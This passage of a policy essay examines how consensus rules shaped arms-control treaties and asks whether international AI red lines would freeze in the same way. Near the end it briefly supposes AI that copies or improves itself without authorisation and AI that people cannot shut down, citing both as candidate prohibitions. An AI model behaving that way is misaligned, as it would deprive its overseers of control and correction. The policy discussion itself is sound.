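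The parties to the CCW agreed on new law in 2001 and 2003, although some news reports on autonomous weapons claim that there has been none since the mid-1990s. The parties have not banned or restricted another kind of weapon since 1996, as the 2003 protocol mainly concerns clearing up after a war.

### Small steps in the BWC

The BWC's additions from this period were weaker. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly information on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they extended the exchange to biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons work. Risse (1992), in *B-Waffen-Übereinkommen*, reports that the 1991 conference adopted its final declaration by consensus. The United States was resisting binding verification at the time but could accept voluntary reports.

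Many members have treated the reports as optional. Tucker writes that only a minority sent them regularly in the early years. Participation has since improved a good deal, but slowly. The number of members reporting first passed 100 in 2023, when it reached 106, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). About 62% of members reported in 2025. There is broad agreement that the reports are not detailed enough to show whether a country is complying.

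In 1996, members of the Biological Weapons Convention filled a gap in its text by agreeing that any use of biological weapons violates the treaty. Kenyon explains in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* that the convention's negotiators had left the ban on use to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Many major powers had joined the protocol while reserving the right to retaliate with the same weapons. The 1996 understanding required almost nothing of a law-abiding member, since a country that had destroyed its biological weapons had none to use. A government with a secret programme could hardly object without drawing attention to itself.

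### How states agreed on chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992, is much harder to explain by low stakes. It bans the weapons completely and requires members to destroy their stocks under the supervision of international inspectors, who also visit commercial plants. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The 2001 BWC draft would have required a majority vote in favour before inspectors could visit a suspect facility.

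The Chemical Weapons Convention was negotiated in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. During the 1970s its members could not agree on inspections, which Western governments demanded and the Soviet bloc rejected as a cover for spying. They did not give a committee a mandate to negotiate a treaty until 1984, the year the UN confirmed that Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agent against Iran. Pictures of the Kurds whom Iraq gassed at Halabja later strengthened public support for a ban.

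The Soviet Union then reversed its position, accepting inspectors at sites where states destroyed their stocks in 1984 and compulsory challenge inspections in 1987. Western governments now had to consider whether they could accept such inspections themselves. An American review found that inspectors with access "anytime, anywhere" might discover unrelated military secrets, such as work on stealth aircraft. The British government had held six practice inspections at very sensitive sites and used them to develop "managed access", under which the host can cover equipment or limit inspectors to a random selection of buildings. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan proposed a system along these lines in 1991.

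Meanwhile, the two countries with the most chemical weapons made their own deal. At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union held about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States held 29,000. In 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The United States still wanted to keep some weapons for retaliation until every country that had them joined the treaty, but it dropped this condition in May 1991, after the Gulf War.

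The end of the Cold War clearly helped with these last steps. It explains less about inspections, because the Soviet Union made its main concession two years before the Berlin Wall fell. A change in Soviet policy made that concession possible.

The chemical industry's support also mattered, since inspectors would have to enter private factories. Companies had disagreed about inspections, but in September 1989 representatives of 95% of the world's producers promised to support a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Kenyon says industry leaders wanted the public to see them supporting the treaty. American firms in particular had a reputation to repair after the Agent Orange scandal and the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal. In return, they obtained strict rules on confidential information.

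Outside experts worked on the practical problems. SIPRI and Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, studied thiodiglycol, according to the Indian research institute IDSA (2012). Printers use thiodiglycol in ink, but it is also used to make mustard gas, so inspectors needed to track it without disrupting ordinary business. In the BWC talks, by contrast, Tucker found private industry groups sceptical of the proposed inspections.

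The final stage of the chemical weapons talks resembled the one Tóth attempted nine years later. In January 1992 the Conference on Disarmament told its committee to aim for a final agreement that year, according to the Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). The German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, produced a complete draft with his own compromises on the disputed points. The United States accepted it on 23 July, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The next day 14 developing countries, including China, India, Iran and Pakistan, proposed joint amendments. Von Wagner offered a package of changes two weeks later.

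Several governments received something specific for their consent:

- China secured a duty on states to destroy chemical weapons they had abandoned abroad, because Japan had left large quantities in China in 1945.
- The United States kept a ban on herbicides out of the binding articles.
- Iran and others obtained a right to request help if someone attacked them with chemical weapons.
- Developing countries won stronger language on trade. Australia also promised, on behalf of the Australia Group, that its members would review their export controls with the aim of removing them for states that complied.

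China, India, Iran and Pakistan were among the countries that later resisted the BWC protocol, again partly because of export controls. In 1992 they had not blocked the chemical treaty, even though it included challenge inspections. This gives some support to Tucker's view that the opponents of the BWC protocol would not have dared to block it alone if the United States had backed it. But the promise on export controls would have been harder to use again, since the Australia Group still existed in 2001.

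The Conference also gave fewer states a veto than the BWC did. It had about 40 members, and another 45 states took part in the 1992 talks as non-members. Iraq, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Syria were non-members, so none could block the text. Egypt was a member and could have blocked it, but it put its position on record, let the treaty pass and then did not sign it.

The United States also proposed, according to FAS, that members refuse to trade in materials related to chemical weapons with countries that did not join. Such a penalty gives countries a reason to join, because they would lose existing trade by staying out.

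The chemical treaty differs from the other cases because its negotiators were writing a new agreement. Without it, countries could have gone on making chemical weapons legally. BWC members were trying to add inspections to a ban they already had, so a member could reject inspections and still benefit from the ban. Chemical factories are also easier to inspect than biological ones, for the reasons American officials later gave against the BWC protocol. Yet, as Tucker points out, the first Bush administration accepted imperfect inspections for chemical weapons and rejected them for biological ones.

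### Asbestos and the chemicals that passed

The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals allows a closer comparison, because its members apply one consensus rule to many similar decisions. When they list a chemical, exporters have to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it, but the chemical is not banned. The treaty began with 27 chemicals in 1998 and had 56 by May 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

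Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the best-known failure. It causes cancer, and members agreed in 2006 that it met all the criteria for listing. But it remained a valuable export, and a single objection is enough to keep a chemical off the list. At the May 2025 meeting, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Belarus, India and Laos opposed listing it. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these countries denied the evidence of harm and others cited economic reasons. Chrysotile was still unlisted in December 2026, and members had put it on the agenda of their next meeting, in 2027.

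The objectors have changed over the years. Canada and Ukraine objected in 2011, according to Insurance Journal (2011), but were not among the six objectors in 2025. Iran objected in 2006 and supported listing in 2025. Belarus had only just joined the treaty when it added its objection. This pattern fits Tsebelis's absorption rule, since winning over one holdout achieves little if others share its position.

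Members added two pesticides to the list in 2025 after long delays. They listed carbosulfan eight years after their scientific committee had recommended listing it. The trade association CropLife opposed the decision, but it had no vote, and no government supported its objection. The other pesticide, fenthion, had been on the agenda for ten years. A few countries had resisted listing it because farmers used it against the quelea, a bird that eats crops across much of Africa.

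Some delegates suspected that the objections to fenthion had ended because nobody made or used it any more. A more experienced observer told Allan and colleagues that the pesticide was still being made, and thought technical help with other ways of controlling the birds might have changed governments' minds. If so, the useful step was to make listing easier to accept for the countries that depended on the chemical. That is harder with chrysotile because its producers want to keep selling it.

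Members still disagree about how to deal with repeated objections. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item from the agenda after three meetings without agreement. Allan and colleagues record that Colombia, the European Union and others suggested holding a vote at that point instead. Kazakhstan later withdrew its proposal, which would have rewarded the blocking states. In 2023 supporters of listing tried to create a separate list for blocked chemicals, which would have applied only to countries that accepted it. They narrowly missed the three-quarters majority they needed.

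The consensus rule is the same for every chemical, so members' interests explain which ones they block. But six governments were able to block chrysotile in a treaty with 167 parties because of the rule. Under a two-thirds or three-quarters vote, members would very probably have listed it years ago. The veto is better justified here than in the CCW, since a listing binds every party, including those that dislike it.

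### What the successes had in common

| Proposal | Result under consensus | What reluctant states stood to lose | Position of the major powers | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Binding protocol | Little, after exceptions for other lasers | The United States dropped its objection before the conference | Strong |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1992 | Binding treaty with inspections | Large stocks and some secrecy | The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to give up most of their stocks | Strong |
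| BWC protocol, 2001 | None | Biodefence secrets and possibly hidden weapons | The United States rejected it, and Russia and China had serious objections | Mostly from specialists |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons, 2026 | No negotiating mandate | Weapons of growing military value | The United States and Russia opposed binding rules | Strong |

States seem to agree more easily when they give up little of military value. This was true of the laser ban, the 1996 understanding on biological weapons and the extension of the CCW to civil wars. Chemical weapons were a partial exception, because the superpowers had spent heavily on them. But both superpowers relied mainly on nuclear weapons to deter each other, and their armies were trained and equipped to survive a chemical attack. Past investment may therefore matter less than how useful a government expects a weapon to be. Autonomous weapons are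 a difficult case by that measure, because the war in Ukraine has made them more attractive.

The major powers also agreed before the two largest successes, on chemical weapons and lasers. By definition, no major power with a veto objects to a consensus decision, so their agreement helps explain the result only if there is evidence that it came first. Perry announced the new American policy before the laser negotiations began, and the superpowers signed their chemical deal two years before the treaty was complete. Smaller states can still block a decision, as they did on chrysotile, but they have found it harder to do so on weapons when the major powers agree.

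Outside pressure worked best on a government that had little to lose by changing course. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch helped start a review inside the Pentagon, which concluded that it could give up the weapon. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have had the support of far more governments than the laser campaign had in early 1995, but they have not changed the position of Russia or the United States. Doswald-Beck worked for one of the organisations that campaigned for the laser ban, so her account may overstate its influence, but the letters from Congress and the timing of Perry's announcement make some influence very likely.

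There are too few cases to determine which condition mattered most, especially since the conditions tended to occur together. Most of the successes also came between 1986 and 2003, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good compared with the previous forty years. Good relations may have produced both the major-power agreement and the willingness to give up weapons. The Rotterdam listings of 2025 show that a consensus body can still add rules in a more hostile period, but they concerned pesticides that no government was determined to defend.

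## What happens when the majority votes or leaves for another forum?

When holdouts block a treaty in a consensus body, other governments have two main options. They can negotiate in another forum under different rules, as they did on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They can also take the blocked text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, as they did with the nuclear test ban in 1996 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Each of the four treaties remains unratified by some major military powers, and the test ban has never taken effect.

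### Landmines

The CCW parties amended their protocol on mines in May 1996 but still allowed armies to lay anti-personnel mines that met certain standards. That October, about 50 governments that wanted a complete ban met in Ottawa. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them with an invitation to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria drafted a text. Governments had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban to get full rights in the final talks, so most opponents stayed away or came only as observers.

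The final talks on banning anti-personnel mines opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if delegates failed to reach consensus. The United States joined late. It wanted an exception for Korea, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines it packaged with anti-tank mines, a nine-year delay, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other countries refused. On 17 September President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, and the next day the conference adopted the ban without a vote. In December 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999.

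The voting rule in Oslo helped produce a stricter text even though nobody voted. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the ban until it got its exceptions. In Oslo, it would have needed the support of more than a third of the voting delegations to do that. However, the rule could not make the United States join the treaty.

Four years later, Tóth saw no point in a biological weapons protocol without the Americans. A landmine ban depended on them less, because farmers in Mozambique or Cambodia were safer if their own governments stopped laying mines, whatever the US Army did in Korea.

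### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and kill civilians later. In November 2006 the CCW's review conference agreed only to discuss the problem further, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them promised to conclude a ban by the end of 2008. On 30 May 2008, in Dublin, 107 countries adopted a treaty by consensus, although their rules would again have allowed a two-thirds vote. The United Kingdom had hoped to keep two types of cluster munition but gave them up in the last days of the negotiations.

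The United States influenced the text without attending the negotiations. Its NATO allies wanted to keep fighting alongside American forces that might use cluster munitions, and the treaty allows members to join military operations with non-members.

Meanwhile the CCW talks continued, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel came to support a weaker protocol there. The draft put to the November 2011 review conference would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have stayed legal if they had a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism, and states could have kept using many that lacked a safeguard for up to twelve years. About 50 states, most of which had signed the 2008 treaty, opposed the draft because it would have given legal approval to weapons that treaty had banned. The conference could not reach consensus, so the protocol failed.

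This time the supporters of stricter rules used the veto. The United States complained that they had given up limits on the countries that held most of the world's cluster munitions. The criticism is fair in principle, but the practical loss may have been small, because the twelve-year delay would have covered at least the first years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which both sides have used these weapons.

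### What the countries outside did

Members of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties have mostly complied with them, destroying more than 55 million stockpiled landmines and nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions. The clearest exception is Ukraine, which belongs to the landmine treaty and has used mines against Russian forces. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

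China, India, Russia and the United States have joined neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but some non-members have changed their conduct. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. According to Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, about 40 have stopped, including the non-members Egypt, Israel and the United States. Open trade in the mines has almost disappeared. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, and said the political climate had made foreign sales hard to approve.

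The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions do not fully explain US restraint. Congress suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the Oslo talks. President Obama limited US use of these mines to Korea in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. The bans probably made mines and cluster munitions more embarrassing to use or supply, but Biden still sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024 because he thought it needed them in a major war.

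These treaties have restrained Russia even less. Russia is outside the landmine treaty, and its forces have mined large areas of Ukraine since 2022. Myanmar's army, also outside the treaty, has laid mines for decades.

Casualty figures are a poor test of either treaty. Landmine Monitor recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and about 6,300 in 2024. Clearance probably helped reduce casualties, but the figures also depend on which wars are under way, and they include people hurt or killed by homemade mines laid by armed groups that cannot join a treaty. The evidence is strongest for the destruction of members' stocks, fairly good for the decline in production and trade, and weak for wartime restraint by countries outside the treaties.

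### Taking a blocked text to a vote

The Conference on Disarmament, which had produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, negotiated a ban on nuclear test explosions from 1994 to 1996. Its Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a complete text with his own compromises, much as Tóth did later. India objected in August 1996 because it wanted the nuclear powers to accept a timetable for disarmament and opposed a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect until India ratified it. India also stopped the Conference from forwarding the text to the United Nations in New York.

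Australia then submitted an identical text to the General Assembly. On 10 September, about three weeks after India's final objection, the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

The vote overcame India's objection to the text but left the disputed clause in place. Under that clause, the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. All 44 had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Russia, China and the United Kingdom insisted that the list include India, Israel and Pakistan, because they did not want to give up testing while those three could still test.

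| Treaty | Adopted | Ratifications needed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | September 1996 | All 44 named states | Not in force |
| Landmine ban | September 1997 | Any 40 | March 1999 |
| Cluster munitions ban | May 2008 | Any 30 | August 2010 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | April 2013 | Any 50 | December 2014 |

About 178 countries have ratified the test ban, but it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states it needs to enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

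Testing nevertheless almost stopped. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and the treaty's adoption. From then until the end of 2025, the only confirmed tests were those by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's monitoring stations are already operating and detected all six North Korean tests.

Here too, some of the restraint predated the treaty. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had stopped testing by 1992. France and China are better evidence of the treaty's influence, since both rushed to finish their last tests in 1996, just before it opened for signature. But the restraint is not secure. The United States has accused Russia and China of conducting explosions too small to detect reliably, and in October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing again.

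Negotiators can move to a new forum and still face a consensus rule, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty. The General Assembly had set up the talks, but the United States agreed in 2009 to support them only if the negotiating conference worked by consensus. A first conference failed in July 2012, when the United States asked for more time. At the second, on 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Mexico argued that the UN had no agreed definition of consensus and suggested that the chair adopt the text anyway, but Russia protested. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

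The only countries that openly objected to the Arms Trade Treaty were ones the others could do without, unlike in the biological weapons talks. The treaty requires exporters to refuse a sale if they know the weapons would be used for genocide or certain war crimes, and to assess other risks before approving any sale. It can work among willing exporters even if an objector such as Syria stays out.

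The Arms Trade Treaty works less well without the largest arms exporters. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. By SIPRI's figures, the United States accounted for 43% of the world's exports of major arms from 2020 to 2024. Russia and India abstained in the vote and did not join. China also abstained, but joined in 2020.

There is little evidence that the treaty has changed what exporters sell. Many European members already had similar rules, so they might have refused the same sales without it. However, a Dutch appeal court relied partly on the treaty in 2024 when it ordered the government to stop sending parts for F-35 fighters to Israel. The Dutch supreme court later returned the decision to the government.

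### A treaty that can tighten by vote

None of these votes could bind a country that refused to join. But members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten some of those limits by a vote that binds even the members that voted against it.

This power covers "adjustments", which change the size or timing of cuts in chemicals that the treaty already controls. Under Article 2, members must first exhaust all efforts at consensus. If those fail, an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries that vote.

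If 100 developing and 40 developed countries vote, the adjustment needs a two-thirds majority of 94 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. The developing countries have enough votes to reach two-thirds alone, but they cannot impose a cut without developed countries' support. Twenty developed countries could block it by voting no, but no single country could.

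An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the members, and no parliament has to ratify it. A country that lost the vote must comply or give a year's notice and leave. To control a new chemical, members need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Members have used adjustments to make the Montreal Protocol much stricter. The original terms would have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-damaging chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, with extra time for developing countries, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. In 2007 they moved up the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes, by ten years. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus and have never needed a vote.

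The possibility of a vote may have encouraged reluctant countries to compromise, but countries also had other strong reasons to agree. Chemical companies were developing substitutes and wanted their competitors to face the same rules. A fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries' extra costs, and trade restrictions made it expensive to stay outside the treaty. These incentives make it hard to tell how much the voting rule added.

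The talks on HFCs, greenhouse gases that replaced some of the older chemicals, suggest that a voting rule does not stop members from seeking consensus. Some members proposed cuts in 2009, but India, China, several Gulf states and others resisted, and formal negotiations did not begin until late 2015. Members could have adopted an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but they waited for consensus, which they reached in October 2016 after giving India, the Gulf states and a few others later deadlines. Outvoting India would have achieved little, because an amendment would not have bound it without its consent.

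### The General Assembly and autonomous weapons

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have won large majorities in the General Assembly every year since 2023. The table gives the votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly. The 2023 figures come from WILPF UK's *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*, the 2024 figures from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, the 2025 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Løvold.

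| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW advance to negotiations |

Small changes in these totals mean little, because some countries miss the vote. In 2024 the number in favour rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the full Assembly a month later. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the increase to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The full Assembly had 152 votes in favour in 2023.

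The change in the American vote matters more. The United States supported the 2024 resolution, which only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed, but voted against the one in 2026. The countries that abstained in the full Assembly in 2024 included China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also abstained, and all four have since left the landmine treaty. Fear of Russia may make these four reluctant to accept limits on several kinds of weapon.

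The 2024 resolution led to the Assembly's first meeting on the subject, in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), officials from 96 countries attended. The Assembly is open to more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW.

With majorities of this size, the Assembly could have set up its own treaty negotiations. Instead, it has asked for reports and talks, and its last two resolutions referred the matter back to the CCW. Many of the governments that voted in favour might have abstained or voted against a resolution moving the negotiations to New York.

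The failure of November 2026 revived calls to leave the CCW. Løvold argues that states serious about the problem will have to pursue rules elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), is more cautious. He thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly willing to act outside the CCW. But he expects a separate process like the one on cluster munitions to depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether those states have the will to act if it produces little.

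By early December 2026 no government appeared to have announced such a process. The most likely organisers had chosen the CCW only weeks before. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, which had helped lead the cluster munitions talks, were among the seven countries that in October proposed a one-year negotiation inside the CCW. Løvold reports that Norway, which hosted the talks on both earlier bans, also called for a strong mandate there.

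On the last night they accepted the compromise, which suggests the same thing. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that a Brazilian diplomat said countries such as Austria and Ireland softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. If they had been ready to start separate talks, a failed conference would have hurt them much less and might even have helped them recruit others. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that the next two years should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate.

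A separate treaty might also attract fewer military powers than the earlier bans did. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and Israel had resisted binding rules alongside the United States. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all belong to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would start with much less military backing if they stayed out.

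### How much the rule decides

In both 1996 and 2013, governments failed to adopt a text by consensus, then adopted the same text by a large majority vote days or weeks later. Their interests had hardly changed in the meantime, so the decision rule clearly made the difference to adoption. The landmine talks suggest that the rule also affects a treaty's content, since the United States could not force its exceptions on the other governments.

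The rule has had much less influence on who joins. No vote in these cases brought in a major power against its will. The extreme example is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which a UN conference adopted by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part or has joined since, and none is known to have given up a weapon because of the treaty.

The CCW's veto is a better explanation for the lack of a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons than for the lack of any treaty on them, because supporters could have left at any time since 2013 to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Others did so over landmines within months of a disappointing result. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty stayed mainly because they wanted the military powers to take part in the negotiations. Staying is easier to defend for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. Many of the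 countries that suffered most from mines, such as Angola and Cambodia, could help themselves by joining a ban, whereas most of the countries developing the most advanced autonomous weapons would stay outside one.

A treaty could still reduce arms sales by countries that refuse to join it. Landmine producers lost most of their export market partly because so many possible buyers had promised not to buy. Companies in Türkiye, Israel or the United States might similarly find fewer customers for a drone that selects its own targets if a hundred countries had banned it. The effect would be weakest among countries that expect to fight a war soon, which are also the most likely buyers.

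## Would international red lines for AI freeze in the same way?

Campaigners want governments to prohibit a range of AI systems and uses, including autonomous weapons. In September 2025 two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state or ministers. As of early December 2026, governments had no such agreement and did not appear to be negotiating one outside the CCW.

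### From prohibitions to voluntary pledges

The campaign does not endorse a particular list, but its organisers give examples of what states might prohibit:

- letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons;
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- releasing AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure by hacking, without control over who uses them;
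- developing AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation;
- developing AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it.

In March 2024, scientists from several countries published IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

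The organisers hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them more fully at a UN meeting in July. They planned that by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite states to negotiate or a group of willing ministers would start treaty talks. Events did not follow this plan. After the Indian summit, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) warned that AI governance was drifting into a void. The July meeting, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was never meant to produce a treaty, as GDN Online reported at the time.

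Governments signed weaker texts that autumn. In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. They wanted companies to test models before release. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Türkiye signed the statement, although it had spoken against a binding instrument on autonomous weapons earlier that month. Neither the United States nor China signed.

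On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Developers promised to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories also promised to work on common evaluation methods and on sharing information about serious incidents, but they did not prohibit anything. CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted the absence of shared risk limits. Thirty months earlier, 27 countries had agreed in Seoul to develop such limits. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

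Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, António Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it finished within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reproduces his outline, which covers testing, transparency and independent oversight, but again includes no prohibitions. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

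Political interest has grown much faster than agreement. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017.

### Where states could adopt red lines

| Forum | How it decides | What it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Co-chairs summarise the discussion | A record of shared views |
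| UN General Assembly | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions | A non-binding resolution, or a treaty text that states can choose to join |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with a veto for each permanent member | A decision that binds all UN members |
| Council of Europe AI convention | All parties must accept an amendment | Binding rules for the parties |
| CCW | Consensus | A protocol on autonomous weapons |
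| G7, G20 and AI summits | Agreement among the governments that take part | A political declaration |
| A new treaty conference | Any rule the participants choose | A treaty for the states that join |

The Global Dialogue has the widest participation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Countries could use the Dialogue to compare views on red lines, but would have to negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

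The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. It has no list of prohibited systems, but Article 16 requires each party to consider for itself whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

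The Council of Europe's AI convention has a stricter amendment clause than either weapons treaty. Under Article 28, the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, which then takes effect only after every party has accepted it. One government could hold up a new red line for all the others just by failing to hold a parliamentary vote. BWC amendments, by contrast, can take effect among the parties that accept them. The Council of Europe has often avoided this problem in its other conventions by writing separate protocols, and states could do the same for AI.

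The G20 may be the next group to attempt a global AI agreement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker one during the United Kingdom's coming presidency, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Russia, China and the United States are all members, so any declaration they accepted would carry political weight, but it would not be a treaty.

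### The argument that red lines would freeze

The histories of the BWC and the CCW suggest a warning about red lines, which has four steps:

1. States will adopt red lines by consensus.
2. Leading AI states will have military and commercial reasons to block tighter ones.
3. AI will change faster than governments can revise a treaty.
4. The first terms will therefore last, while the protection they give shrinks.

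The campaign's organisers already accept part of this. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which they consider a reason to think agreement is feasible. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program predicts nearly the same thing. A modest first agreement does little harm if states can strengthen it later, so the warning depends on whether they can.

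### Would the agreement need consensus?

Nobody has begun to negotiate an AI treaty, so its decision rule is not settled. The declarations of 2026 needed only the consent of the governments that signed them. The United States could refuse to sign in Paris, but it could not stop other countries from signing. Willing states could write a treaty in the same way and update it later without the consent of countries that stayed out.

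A treaty that included the United States and China would be different, because either could refuse a change or leave under any voting rule. If the two made a separate agreement, both would have to consent to any change. The warning therefore applies even without a formal consensus rule, as long as there are a few countries that the others cannot do without, and in AI there are at least two.

### Would the leading states block tighter rules?

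A government that leads in AI may expect military superiority and large profits from keeping its lead, and may fear that a rival would cheat on an agreement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Poor relations between the two leading countries have also made agreement harder. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held that July, describes their growing division.

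Countries that are trying to catch up may object too. India or Brazil could see a limit on the size of new models as a way to preserve the lead of countries that already have large ones. India made a similar complaint about the nuclear test ban.

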